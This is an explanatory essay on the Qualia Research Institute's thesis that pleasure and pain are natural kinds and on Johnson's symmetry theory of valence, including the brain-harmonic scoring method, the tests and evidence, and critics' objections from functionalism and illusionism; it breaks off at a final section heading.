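# Valence realism: the Qualia Research Institute's thesis that pleasure and pain are natural kinds

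## What does it mean to say that pleasure and pain are objectively real?

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Burning a hand has strongly negative valence, taking a hot bath on a cold evening has positive valence, and looking at a blank wall usually has almost none. Valence realism is the thesis that there is an objective fact about the valence of every conscious state, whether in a person, an octopus or anything else, and that someone with the right theory and instruments could in principle measure it. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson proposed the thesis in *Principia Qualia* (2016). The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small non-profit group in San Francisco, has built its work on it.

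Valence is a property of an experience, not of the activity that produces it. QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, an article in the institute's wiki, gives the example of lying on a beach, which may not be pleasant for someone who feels restless. Listening to a catchy song and working on a hard problem can each be enjoyable alone but unpleasant together. QRI finds valence, also known by the older name "hedonic tone", in sounds, smells and thoughts as well as bodily sensations, and holds that most experiences mix pleasant and unpleasant elements. People use these terms differently, which causes needless disputes. For instance, *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* reserves "valence" for something closer to motivation and uses "hedonic tone" for pleasantness.

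Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the hurt of a burn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this common use of the word from a narrower one, found in Daniel Dennett's work, in which qualia are nonphysical, impossible to describe and known infallibly by the person who has them. Philosophers who deny that qualia exist sometimes mean only qualia in the narrower sense. Johnson cannot mean qualia in that sense, since he wants to describe them mathematically and doubts that people report them reliably.

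A natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. Gold is an example, since every gold atom has 79 protons and much of how gold behaves follows from that. Whether a plant is a weed, however, depends on whether a gardener wants it there, so a botanist could know everything about a dandelion's chemistry and still not know if it was a weed. QRI claims that valence is a natural kind, as gold is. Johnson limits this claim to valence and accepts that everyday emotion words may well not refer to natural kinds at all.

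### From two blogs to an institute

Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who trained in computational psychology at Stanford, began writing about consciousness on his blog Qualia Computing in 2015. Johnson started his own blog, Opentheory, a year later and published *Principia Qualia* there. According to QRI's timeline, Romeo Stevens joined them in 2017, and the three incorporated the institute in December 2018. It ran on only about $125,000 in total over roughly its first two years, and its founders deliberately kept it outside universities. Johnson and Gómez Emilsson directed the research together.

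Johnson later left QRI and, in June 2023, published *Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence*. QRI's wiki article on his earlier book, *PrincipiaQualia*, describes the 2023 work as mostly an abbreviated version of the book. Gómez Emilsson stayed, and Closer to Truth's *QRI's State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* lists him as president and director of research. QRI still subscribes to all three principles on which Johnson based his case.

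### The three principles

The thesis starts from qualia formalism, Johnson's claim that for any conscious experience there exists in principle "a mathematical object isomorphic to its phenomenology", where phenomenology means how the experience feels. Two things are isomorphic when their parts match one to one and every relation among the parts of one holds among the matching parts of the other. The object would therefore describe the experience completely and contain nothing that the experience lacks.

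Johnson took this aim from integrated information theory (IIT), the work of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Tononi starts from five properties he thinks every experience has and turns each into a requirement on physical systems. He then computes, for a given system, a mathematical structure that is supposed to match its experience and a number, Φ, for how much consciousness there is. Johnson himself discusses objections to the formulas, and *a review of principia qualia* recounts the main ones: nobody has formally derived Φ from the requirements, the formula has changed with each revision, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found a simple kind of network that would score far above a human brain. Johnson keeps Tononi's goal without committing to particular formulas. In a later primer, he argues that if a perfect mathematical description of an experience is possible, the experience's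 pleasantness must be "baked into" that description somehow.

Qualia structuralism adds that the object "has a rich set of formal structures". At a minimum, Johnson expects a topology, meaning facts about what connects with what, such as the fact that an experience is one whole rather than several disjoint ones. More speculatively, he expects a geometry in which the points form a metric space, with a rule *d* that gives the distance between any two of them. The distance is zero only when the points coincide, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*). Such distances would represent similarities between qualia, such as orange looking more like red than like blue.

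Johnson gives four reasons for expecting a geometry, some stronger than others. Two are that IIT gives its output in a vector space and that physicists describe the world with a wave function in Hilbert space, but theorists chose these formats for other purposes. The other two, that colours combine as vectors do and that people experience space geometrically, count for more because they are facts about experience. However, they concern sight and space, and pleasure might be structured differently.

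Valence realism is the last of the three. Johnson calls valence "a crisp phenomenon of conscious states" and holds that it admits of a measure. A little notation shows how it leans on the other two. Write *M*(*e*) for the mathematical object that matches an experience *e*, and *V*(*e*) for the valence of that experience. Formalism is the claim that *M*(*e*) always exists, structuralism the claim that it has an inner organisation, and valence realism the claim that *V*(*e*) exists. Put together, they lead Johnson to expect a rule

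*V*(*e*) = *f*(*M*(*e*)),

with *f* short enough to write down as an equation. Without *M* there is nothing for *f* to work on. Without structure in *M*, *f* could only be an endless table with one entry per experience, and nobody could work out an entry they had not already seen. Pains and pleasures might still have definite sizes in such a world, but no science could predict them. The dependence is therefore mostly about whether anyone could discover the law.

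The word "measure" also implies more than a ranking. We can rank experiences because some feel better than others, but a ranking doesn't determine whether a migraine is twice or a hundred times as bad as a stubbed toe. Johnson must also assume that each experience has a value as a whole. If most experiences are mixed, there must then be a fact about how the sweetness and the ache in a bittersweet memory add up. He asserts this assumption more than he argues for it.

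Johnson defends each principle by asking what would follow if it were false. If formalism were false, consciousness would be a rare phenomenon that cannot be quantified at all, which the history of science makes unlikely. If structuralism were false, people could not predict their own future feelings as well as they do. These arguments are reasonable, if loose. The case for valence realism is weaker. Johnson argues that without it nobody could say much about ethics with any confidence, and that people behave as if some experiences were objectively better than others. But people would behave the same way if each of them had only a rough personal ranking of experiences. And an unwelcome consequence for ethics is not evidence about what exists. QRI concedes this elsewhere, saying that if the universe is amoral, one should not adopt a false theory of consciousness to make it seem moral.

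### What the thesis excludes, and what it leaves open

Johnson and QRI repeatedly describe valence as "crisp" and "frame-invariant". Crisp means that there is an exact fact about valence, with no borderline cases that someone has to settle by decision. Frame-invariant, a term from physics, means that something is the same for all observers. Observers who move differently will disagree about an electron's speed but agree about its charge, and QRI holds that valence is invariant in the same way as charge.

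Pleasure and pain could be objectively real without being natural kinds. "Rocks of less than a kilogram" is an exact class on which all observers can agree, but nobody expects to find laws about it. The thesis makes the further claim that pleasant states in every conscious system share one underlying property, as gold atoms share a proton number. QRI therefore requires a theory of valence to hold anywhere in the universe and for any brain architecture.

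Several more modest views of pleasure and pain are then false. One is that valence is only a useful summary, like a cost-of-living index. The prices in the index are real, but the single figure depends on which goods a statistician puts in the basket. Another is that valence depends on the observer, so that two scientists could read the same state as agony or as nothing much and neither would be mistaken. (QRI's quarrel with functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does in a system, is largely about this.)

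The thesis also denies that a person's own report settles the matter. QRI suggests that parts of a brain that contribute nothing to what its owner can report may still suffer. Yet reports remain the main evidence, and when Johnson imagines an ideal test of his theory, he checks it against the valences people report. A valence realist has to trust reports enough to calibrate an instrument with them, but still let its readings override them. The makers of the first thermometers had the same problem with the feeling of warmth. They solved it by using melting ice and boiling water as fixed points, but nobody has yet found fixed points for valence.

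Valence realism is separate from the symmetry theory of valence (STV), Johnson's hypothesis that valence is the symmetry of the mathematical object representing an experience. STV depends on valence realism, which could be true even if STV is false. For example, *a review of principia qualia* calls valence realism "likely enough to be a worthy hypothesis" but forcefully rejects symmetry. In *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021), Gómez Emilsson credits Johnson with the symmetry idea and says he was sceptical at first, taking about three years to accept it. QRI has committed to looking for another theory if STV turns out to be false.

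The thesis also does not entail moral realism, the view that there are objective facts about what is good or what anyone ought to do. If a perfect meter read −8 for a toothache, the toothache would be that unpleasant, but it would take a further premise to conclude that anyone ought to relieve it. Johnson clearly wants that premise, and he calls an understanding of valence critical to any sane theory of ethics.

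### Johnson's argument for looking below the brain

The positive case begins with a criticism of affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion. Researchers in the field mostly explain valence by its function, such as encoding value, driving learning, or shifting an animal between boldness and caution. Johnson objects that each of these accounts has exceptions, the most important being the gap between wanting and liking. The two usually occur together, as in the example of food in *wanting and liking*, where wanting is the drive to get it to one's mouth and liking is the pleasure of the taste. But the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that largely distinct systems support them. Wanting relies heavily on dopamine, while liking depends more on opioid and related signals in a few small "hedonic hotspots". Addiction can leave a person with strong wanting and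 little liking, and QRI cites advanced meditative states as the reverse, great pleasure with hardly any desire. If wanting and liking can separate in this way, valence cannot simply be motivation.

Anatomy does not supply a definition either. Some brain regions contribute far more to pleasure than others, but the same hotspot can produce aversion when an animal feels threatened. Damage to one such region, the ventral pallidum, makes rats react with disgust to things they normally enjoy. The painkiller acetaminophen dulls pleasure along with pain. Pain is easier to cause than pleasure but harder to locate in the brain. Johnson concludes that nobody knows which properties are necessary or sufficient to make a region a "pleasure center".

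More data might not help. Johnson cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely. They found interesting patterns, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Johnson distinguishes truths about valence that hold only of brains like ours, with their accidents of evolution, from truths, if there are any, that hold of every conscious system. This distinction is central to his argument. Neuroscientists have collected the first kind. He argues that anything that passes through a brain will look complicated, so their messy findings are compatible with valence itself being simple. He thinks theories that start from how experience feels, or from the brain's large-scale workings, will not reach a simple law, because there is no reason to expect those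 levels to correspond neatly to the underlying physics. He therefore wants to work from the bottom up, as physicists did with charge and spin.

The first steps are sound, and the evidence on wanting and liking counts against one tempting definition of valence. The last step does not follow. A field may lack a tidy account of its subject because it has missed a law or because no such law exists. Electromagnetic phenomena seemed unrelated until one set of equations explained them. The phenomena that biologists once attributed to *élan vital*, a supposed life force, also seemed unrelated, but they turned out to be ordinary chemistry with no single law behind them. Johnson has granted that consciousness could turn out like either case. *A review of Principia Qualia* adds that if feelings do not correspond neatly to the underlying physics, it is unclear why a theory that starts from the physics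 should ever arrive at feelings.

There are also too few cases to compare. Johnson notes that the core circuits of emotion are much the same in all mammals studied, which common descent explains well enough. To distinguish a law of valence from a feature of mammalian brains, researchers would want a very different kind of conscious system and a mathematical description of it, but Johnson acknowledges that no validated description of that kind exists for any system. He instead asks what sort of mathematical property valence would have to be.

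## How would symmetry make an experience pleasant, and has the idea been tested?

Johnson proposes the symmetry theory of valence (STV) as the missing rule *f*. Under STV, the more symmetrical the object *M*(*e*), the more pleasant the experience *e*.

### How Johnson arrives at symmetry

Johnson has no actual *M*(*e*) to examine, so he reasons from its match with the experience. He argues that any clean distinction among features of the experience also applies to features of *M*(*e*). He can therefore ask what kind of feature valence is and look for a mathematical property of the same kind.

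He judges valence to be global, simple, atomic and important. A good mood affects everything in the visual field, whereas a patch of green fills only part of it. Valence also seems easy to describe, has no obvious parts, and matters to whoever is having the experience. Symmetry is similar in that it belongs to a shape as a whole, takes one line to define, and appears throughout mathematics and physics.

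Johnson also finds hints in pleasures that evolution does not easily explain, especially music. Consonance seems to affect which sounds infants find pleasant at two and four months old, and hearing two favourite songs at once is much worse than hearing one. He suspects that evolution built the human taste for music on some basic law about experience. He accepts that these hints only narrow the search and do not let him deduce the answer.

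They narrow it less than he suggests. The number of points in an object and the number of its dimensions are also global, simple and important. An isomorphism preserves relations among parts, but that doesn't guarantee that a feature people care about will match a property mathematicians care about. The argument makes symmetry a reasonable guess, but most of the support for STV would have to come from evidence.

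### Counting symmetries

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves it exactly as it was. An object's symmetries form its symmetry group, and Johnson takes the size of this group as the standard measure of symmetry. A square has eight symmetries: turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and flips across four lines. An oblong has four, because quarter turns and diagonal flips don't leave it as it was. Moving one corner of the square usually leaves only one symmetry, the turn of 0 degrees.

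However small the nudge, the number of symmetries falls from eight to one. Feelings don't seem to behave like this, since a faint itch makes a hot bath only slightly less pleasant. Johnson acknowledged the problem in his 2023 paper, which QRI quotes: "it only takes one point out of position to break a symmetry". He also noted an opposite effect, since extra dimensions make room for more symmetries. Four points on a flat sheet can have at most eight, but four points in space can form a regular tetrahedron, which has 24. He does not know which effect would be stronger in an object as large as a human mind. One substitute he offers for counting symmetries is compressibility, or how much a description can be shortened without losing information, because a symmetrical pattern can be described by one part and a rule for repeating it.

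Music has the same difficulty. Tones of 200 and 300 Hz together make a pattern that repeats every hundredth of a second, while the pattern from 200 and 283 Hz repeats only once a second. The first pair has much more symmetry over time, and it sounds smoother. But the pattern from 200 and 301 Hz also repeats only once a second, and that pair sounds almost the same as 200 and 300. QRI accepts that a measure of symmetry based on simple ratios jumps in this way, and points to work on smoother measures.

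Pain is harder to represent than pleasure, because every object has at least one symmetry and the size of its symmetry group therefore cannot be negative. Johnson instead distinguishes symmetry, antisymmetry and asymmetry, which are meant to correspond to pleasant, unpleasant and neutral experience. His examples are a major chord, nails on a chalkboard and white noise. Gómez Emilsson, in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, expects some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly symmetrical, with a few defects that cause intense dissonance. By analogy, the nudged square would be agony and a random scribble would be roughly neutral. Both have exactly one symmetry, so group size cannot distinguish them, and STV needs a second quantity to measure how badly an object falls short of being symmetrical. Johnson thought he could define one, but held back because he feared that a formula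 for suffering would be dangerous.

### From a brain scan to a score

Since QRI can't determine *M*(*e*), it uses a stand-in based on connectome-specific harmonic waves (CSHW), a method developed by the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy. CSHW describes brain activity as a sum of natural resonances of the brain's wiring. The usual comparison is with sand on a vibrating metal plate, which settles into a different pattern at each of the plate's natural frequencies.

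*Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness* gives the calculation. Researchers start from a map of which points on the cortex connect to which. They turn it into a matrix Δ, the graph Laplacian, which compares the activity at each point with the activity at the points connected to it. They then solve

Δ*φ*ₖ = *λ*ₖ*φ*ₖ.

Each solution *φ*ₖ is a pattern spread over the cortex, called a harmonic. The number *λ*ₖ is small when the pattern changes gradually from point to point and large when it is fine-grained. In this case there were 18,715 harmonics. Researchers can describe the activity in a scan as a mixture of these patterns and list the power of each.

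In *Quantifying Bliss* (2017), Gómez Emilsson treated that list as a chord and proposed a way to score it, the consonance dissonance noise signature (CDNS). The method first sets aside as noise any activity the harmonics cannot explain. It then scores how much each pair of harmonics clashes. Two tones clash when their frequencies are close but not identical, within a range called the critical band, and Gómez Emilsson assumes that brain harmonics do the same. Finally, the method subtracts the total clash from the total possible interaction and counts the remainder as consonance.

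This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose a brain has only three active resonances, with frequencies 20, 30 and 32 and powers 5, 3 and 2, in arbitrary units. Suppose also that a pair's possible interaction is the smaller of its two powers, and that half of the interaction between the resonances at 30 and 32 clashes.

| Pair | Possible interaction | Dissonance | Consonance |
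|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 and 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 and 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 6 |

If the third resonance moved from 32 to 40 with the same power, the dissonance would fall to zero and the consonance would rise to 7. The full method gives a spectrum, rather than a single number, for each of consonance, dissonance and noise.

Gómez Emilsson drew specific predictions from this that experiments could show to be false. Consonance should rise with pleasure, dissonance with displeasure, and noise with emotional flatness. MDMA should produce strong high-frequency consonance with little dissonance or noise. Common antidepressants (SSRIs) should reduce both consonance and dissonance and add noise, while psychedelics should increase both and reduce noise.

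But CDNS mostly measures an absence of clashes rather than symmetry, because a pair of harmonics counts as consonant if its frequencies are far apart, whether or not they form a simple ratio. The musical analogy is also loose. Tones clash because of their frequencies in time, whereas the frequencies of connectome harmonics are spatial, as *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness* stresses. Gómez Emilsson wants to compare harmonics in both space and time, which would require more than a list of spatial patterns and their powers.

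The list of resonances depends on how researchers compute them. *Geometric constraints on human brain function* describes a simpler method that uses the shape of the cortex instead of its wiring. The resulting resonances gave a compact description of brain activity across 47 comparisons between tasks. Scoring the same scan with a different set of resonances could well give a different CDNS.

### Toes, rocks and dark rooms

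Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, objected in 2021 that Johnson had never defined the symmetry he meant. Byrnes could not think of any interesting symmetry of a brain or of an experience. The definition matters even for simple shapes. If only the connections between corners count, and not the lengths of the sides, an oblong has the same eight symmetries as a square, because both are four points joined in a ring. Likewise, how symmetrical an experience is depends on which relations belong in *M*(*e*).

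Johnson conceded that STV is a "dependent formalism", which relies on a full theory of consciousness that does not exist yet. He thought the right measure of symmetry would be obvious once that theory existed. QRI suggests preferring whichever object stays closest to the physical description of the brain, and doubts that plausible candidates would differ much in symmetry. STV alone therefore does not yet assign a valence to anything.

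Byrnes also pointed out that when a stubbed toe hurts so much that he can think of nothing else, his experience is awful even though it is simple and highly compressible. QRI's answer is in the 2020 overview, where Gómez Emilsson describes bodily pain as full of pinch points and breaks, and expects extreme states, whether pleasant or unpleasant, to contain little information. But the first test Johnson proposed was whether more pleasant brain states are more compressible, other things being equal. If agony is highly compressible too, compressibility might indicate only how intense a feeling is, not whether it is good or bad.

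Jessica Taylor also objects, in *A review of Principia Qualia*, that symmetrical physical things such as uniform rocks would count as happy. STV concerns the object that represents an experience, so if a rock has no experience, the theory doesn't apply to it and the objection fails. But the objection does count against the shortcut that makes STV testable now. Johnson assumes that symmetry in brain activity roughly implies symmetry in *M*(*e*), and that it shows up at almost every scale. The rock example shows how the first assumption can fail, since something can be physically symmetrical without having a symmetrical *M*(*e*).

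The dark-room problem began as an objection to a different theory, that brains try to minimise prediction errors. A dark, quiet room is very predictable, so the theory seems to imply that everyone should sit in one, but people don't. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the puzzle to symmetry in *Jhanas and the Dark Room Problem* (2021). If regularity is pleasant, people should prefer a metronome to a symphony.

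Gómez Emilsson replied in *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* that pleasantness depends on the regularity of the inner state, not of the stimulus. Most people in a dark room are restless, and boredom adds dissonance, which pushes them towards something new. A symphony is varied enough to prevent boredom and regular enough to absorb the listener. Someone who could concentrate completely on the metronome would find it even more blissful than the symphony, and he reports having done so.

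The reply is coherent, and some experienced meditators agree with it, but it weakens evidence that QRI often appeals to. If regular stimuli can produce irregular states, then pretty faces, cathedrals and major chords are weak evidence for STV. And without an independent way to measure inner symmetry, defenders of STV can explain away any regular but dull stimulus by saying that the boredom it produces is an irregular state.

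### Tests and forecasts

Besides the experiment on compressibility, Johnson proposed two others in 2016. In the first, researchers would stimulate the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, with magnetic pulses at harmonic frequencies such as 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 Hz. They would then try slightly mistuned frequencies, such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98, 6.02 and 7.99 Hz, which should feel much less pleasant. The largest mistuning in his list is 0.07 Hz. At that difference, the tuned and mistuned pulses would take about 14 seconds to drift one cycle apart, so the two versions would start out almost identical. The second experiment would be cheaper and would use an earpiece that stimulates the vagus nerve in time with music. Harmonious music with matching pulses should feel best, and dissonant noise with dissonant pulses should feel "pretty awful".

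Gómez Emilsson later described a sharper test. QRI holds that the brain's pleasure centres work like tuning knobs, and that activating them feels good only because it brings large-scale harmony to brain activity. If so, inducing that harmony while suppressing the pleasure centres should still feel good, and activating the centres while blocking the harmony should not. Most rival theories imply the opposite.

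In 2019 Johnson put his confidence in qualia formalism at 80% or more, in STV at 95% if formalism is true, and in CDNS as a good proxy for symmetry in humans at 70%. Multiplied together, these give about 53%. He hoped to confirm or refute STV within a year if research partnerships came through. He said the best existing method of estimating valence from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, explained about 16% of the variation in people's reports, and he expected to do far better.

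Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought valence was more likely to come from many interlocking mechanisms. He said he would bet $10,000 at even odds that STV would not bring about the "new science and era of emotional well-being" Johnson hoped for. In 2021 a neuroscience student at Princeton asked for a simpler test, in which QRI would scan people while they did things that made them feel peaceful or bad and see whether CDNS changed. She asked repeatedly whether such evidence existed, and Johnson did not produce any. By then QRI had the software to run a full CSHW analysis, which makes the lack of evidence harder to excuse, though the institute was short of money.

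No published study seems to have filled the gap since, though researchers have used connectome harmonics for other purposes. *Connectome harmonic decomposition of human brain dynamics reveals a landscape of consciousness* reports one pattern for loss of consciousness, under anaesthesia or after brain injury, and the opposite pattern for ketamine and LSD. This is good evidence that harmonics track something about consciousness, but the patterns concern whether and how people are conscious, not how pleasant their experience is.

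The closest evidence on pleasure comes from jhana, eight states of deep concentration in Buddhist meditation, some of them intensely blissful. Gómez Emilsson cited an earlier study that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The study found smoothly repeating patterns during jhana, including seizure-like activity. Ordinary seizures are usually unpleasant, and he attributes the difference to the harmonic structure of the activity in jhana. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the data.

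Newer studies provide mixed evidence. Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal neurophenomenology of advanced concentration absorption meditation*, studied one expert with EEG and a very powerful MRI scanner. They found stronger connections across the whole brain and a breakdown of its usual division into modules, which is at least compatible with a more uniform state. *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing* (2025) covers 29 sessions with one meditator who had more than 20,000 hours of practice. Measures of non-oscillatory activity distinguished the jhana states better than measures of synchronised rhythms did, which is a mild problem for a theory built on resonance. Neither study was designed to test STV. Each involved only one meditator, and jhana differs from ordinary waking in attention and much else besides pleasure.

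The evidence for compressibility is no stronger. Johnson's prediction implies that blissful meditation should lower signal diversity, which is roughly how hard a brain signal is to compress. But *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) cites several studies in which signal diversity rose during meditation and several in which it fell.

The evidence from everyday emotion is also unclear. *Impact of negative links on the structural balance of brain functional network* describes an EEG experiment with pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The researchers counted "negative links", pairs of electrodes whose signals were less in step than they had been for neutral pictures. Pleasant pictures produced more of these links than unpleasant ones in the slow theta band and fewer in the faster beta band. So a rough measure of how well the brain's rhythms fit together can give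 opposite results at different frequencies, and a single score needs a principled way to combine the results across frequencies.

QRI has meanwhile moved on to other questions. According to Closer to Truth, Gómez Emilsson began studying cessations in 2024, moments when meditators report that consciousness briefly stops, and proposed low information content as a proxy for symmetry near them. *QRI Presents* describes the institute's 2024–2025 work as mostly building and testing models of what people experience on the psychedelic DMT.

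### Why a correlation would not settle it

Even if someone ran the scanner study and CDNS closely tracked people's ratings, that would not show that pleasure is symmetry. It would still be an impressive result, and it would make the method useful whatever pleasure turned out to be.

Johnson himself described an alternative in 2017, which he calls the symmetry theory of homeostatic regulation. On this view, brains tend towards symmetrical states because doing so keeps them stable, much as bodies maintain a steady temperature. Pleasure might then be a signal that this regulation is working well. Symmetry and pleasure would rise and fall together in every healthy human, but they would be different things, and a conscious system that regulated itself in another way could feel wonderful without any symmetry. Johnson allows that either theory, both or neither could be true.

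The experiment on pleasure centres would help, because it could show that harmony feels good even without the usual reward mechanisms. But artificial harmony might feel good only because it satisfies the regulating system. To separate the two theories, researchers would need to induce symmetry that this system cannot detect, or find a conscious creature whose brain does not regulate itself this way. They would also need a way to know how that creature felt without assuming STV.

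## Is valence one thing in nature, or many things under one word?

Byrnes doubts valence realism itself as well as STV. In their 2021 exchange he told Johnson that pleasure and suffering are learned concepts, loaded with social associations, and need not match any natural category of processes in the brain. Johnson agreed that this was the question in dispute and called it one of the most interesting in the universe.

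A learned concept can still pick out a natural kind. Children learn the word "gold" from rings and coins, and "weed" from watching someone garden, but only gold is a natural kind. Byrnes claims only that pleasure may be more like weeds. To find out, he would list what pleasure does, such as making people continue or repeat whatever they enjoy. If some part of the brain caused everything on the list, by mechanisms he could follow, he would happily call it a pleasure centre, though he isn't sure there is one. Johnson thinks this leaves open the main question of what makes that part a pleasure centre.

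### A video game and a fluid

Byrnes expects valence to be part of a computation that helped human ancestors survive. He imagines someone watching the bits in a computer's memory while it runs Super Mario, and proposing that Mario is doing well when the bits come in long runs, like 1111100011110000, and badly when they alternate, like 10101010. Byrnes says this might conceivably be true, but it would be a coincidence and explain nothing. Mario's progress depends on how the program uses the bits, and another machine could store the same game in different patterns.

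Johnson agreed about the game but thought brains might work differently. If a brain computes with harmonics and tends to move towards harmony, its large-scale structure could reveal how well it is doing. Another defender of STV compared valence to viscosity, which is a real property of a fluid even though no single molecule has it.

Each comparison assumes its own answer, since Mario's progress depends on how a program uses its parts and viscosity is a physical property. Viscosity does show that a simple large-scale property can be real, but physicists can also explain how forces between molecules produce it and how it slows a falling ball. Byrnes wanted a similar explanation of how an injury, which begins as a signal in a few nerves, changes the harmony of a whole brain, and how that harmony then reaches the particular circuits that make someone cry out. The defender suggested that electromagnetic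 fields carry the influence. Johnson suggested that small regions and the larger regions containing them each tend towards symmetry, so that information can pass between scales. Neither offered a worked-out model.

Byrnes also doubted that symmetry could carry enough information, because people can tell arm pain from guilt. A reader replied that "What is the problem?" and "How bad is it?" may be separate questions, and that a single number could answer the second. Byrnes said he believed this himself. So he and Johnson both allow that badness might be a single quantity in a human brain, but they disagree about what makes that quantity badness.

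### Valence as a role

A functionalist identifies valence by what it does. Byrnes later developed such an account in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*. He proposes that the brain attaches a signal to a thought, such as the thought of opening a window. If the signal is positive, the thought persists and may lead to action; if it is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. He compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise tumbles in a random new direction. He guesses that the human signal descends from a similar one in tiny worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

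This signal concerns motivation, so the thought of walking upstairs to fetch a sweater can have a positive signal even though the walk isn't pleasant. Byrnes treats pleasure as a different signal in a different part of the brain, and also describes it by its role. A pleasurable state is roughly a stable one that a person wants to stay in while it lasts and return to afterwards.

Functionalists can disagree about how many mechanisms fill such a role. Byrnes has a few central signals in mind, whereas Shlegeris expects many interlocking mechanisms. Functionalism alone doesn't make valence subjective. Filtering blood is a functional role, and it is an objective fact that kidneys fill it. To show that functionalism conflicts with valence realism, Johnson needed a further argument that a system's functions depend on who is interpreting it.

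### Johnson's case against functionalism

Johnson (2017), in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, made that argument and several others. The Foundational Research Institute was a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering, especially in the far future. Brian Tomasik, one of its founders, holds that "consciousness", like "life", refers to a loose collection of processes whose boundaries are "up to us to define".

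Johnson objected that FRI could not both treat suffering as the worst thing in the universe and deny there is an objective fact about where it occurs. He imagined a campaign against "gnireffus" (suffering spelled backwards) whose leaders admit that nobody can objectively tell whether anything contains gnireffus. Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, replied that "table" is just as vague, yet nobody finds talking about tables problematic. Johnson answered that such words work in familiar settings, while FRI wanted to apply "suffering" to simulated brains and video-game characters, cases that ordinary usage doesn't cover.

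Daniel's reply is not enough, because people disagree about more than borderline cases. Tomasik believes that animals suffer extensively, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also thinks of minds as computations, is confident that animals are not conscious at all. Johnson is right that Tomasik's view gives the two men no way to settle this. That doesn't make the view false, because there may be no fact to find. Johnson's theory can't settle the matter yet either, since nobody knows how to work out *M*(*e*) for a dog.

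Johnson's most serious argument is that no objective fact determines which computation a physical system is performing, so if suffering is a computation, no objective fact determines whether the system suffers. His example is a bag of popcorn being shaken. With enough ingenuity, an observer could match the successive arrangements of the popcorn to the steps of a program that simulates torture, or match the same arrangements to the steps of a harmless program.

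Tomasik had already granted the premise in his writing, where he called computations "observer-relative". He replied that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others. Johnson agreed and asked for a systematic account of which ones are.

A partial criterion for simulation is possible. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 would have shown 9 if someone had entered 4 and 5. The popcorn has no comparable response to other inputs. The observer has to work out the simulation separately and then match its steps to whatever the popcorn happened to do, and this matching doesn't determine what would have happened with a different input. If a system must also be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it never received, the popcorn is not simulating anything.

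This requirement leaves some ambiguity. A circuit that produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage means "true", but "or" if low voltage means "true". Its causes and effects are the same under both readings, though, and a functionalist can say that pain depends on causes and effects, not on labels. Johnson's argument is therefore strong against Tomasik, who concedes that computations depend on the observer, but much weaker against functionalists who don't concede this.

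Johnson also borrows some puzzles from Aaronson. If a computer simulates someone's brain three times to check for errors, are there three experiences? Would a giant table listing the brain's response to every possible input be conscious, even if nobody ever used it? Functionalists need to answer these questions, and plausible answers are hard to find. But the puzzles are about whether a system is conscious, and they would be just as hard if nothing ever felt good or bad.

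### Keeping the predictions and deleting the feelings

Matthew Barnett, who debated Johnson online in 2019, is an illusionist. He thinks experience seems to have special felt qualities, or qualia, but has none. He said that even successful predictions would not persuade him of QRI's philosophy. When two theories predict the same results, as Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older ether theory do, physicists usually prefer the simpler one. If QRI predicted people's moods from brain scans, Barnett would keep the mathematics and drop the claim that symmetry is how pleasure feels. If QRI merely defined valence as symmetry, he could drop the definition without losing any predictions.

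Johnson largely agreed. He said QRI didn't need anyone to believe in qualia, and that a functionalist could remove all mention of them and use whatever predictions worked. But he thought the functionalist could not copy the "generator", the way of thinking that had produced the predictions. Barnett replied that with the full mathematical framework he would have the generator too, and that qualia would add nothing to it.

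Johnson also compared STV to a very early draft of James Clerk Maxwell's equations. In 1600 it was reasonable to doubt that lightning, static and magnets had anything deep in common. It was less reasonable in 1862, after Maxwell had described them mathematically, and even less so in the age of the iPhone. Barnett objected that physicists had only added more mathematics to their picture of the world, whereas QRI also attributes mental properties to matter. Johnson rejected the charge of dualism and described himself as a monist, someone who thinks there is only one kind of stuff.

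The comparison helps Johnson against a sceptic who doubts that any simple law lies behind pleasant experiences, because enough surprising and accurate predictions would make that doubt unreasonable. It doesn't help him against Barnett, because an idea can lead to discoveries without being true. Maxwell, for example, reached his equations partly by imagining spinning vortices in an ether, and later physicists kept the equations but dropped the ether.

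A better reply to Barnett is that qualia are unlike the ether. Physicists introduced the ether to explain what they observed, while most people would say that the hurt of a toothache is itself something they observe. A theory of toothache that leaves out the hurt seems to leave out what it was supposed to explain. Illusionists answer that they only have to explain why people are convinced that the hurt is there. But this dispute is about consciousness in general and applies to the look of red as much as to pain. Even an illusionist can ask whether all the brain states people call pleasant have something in common.

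### An agent that seeks what feels bad

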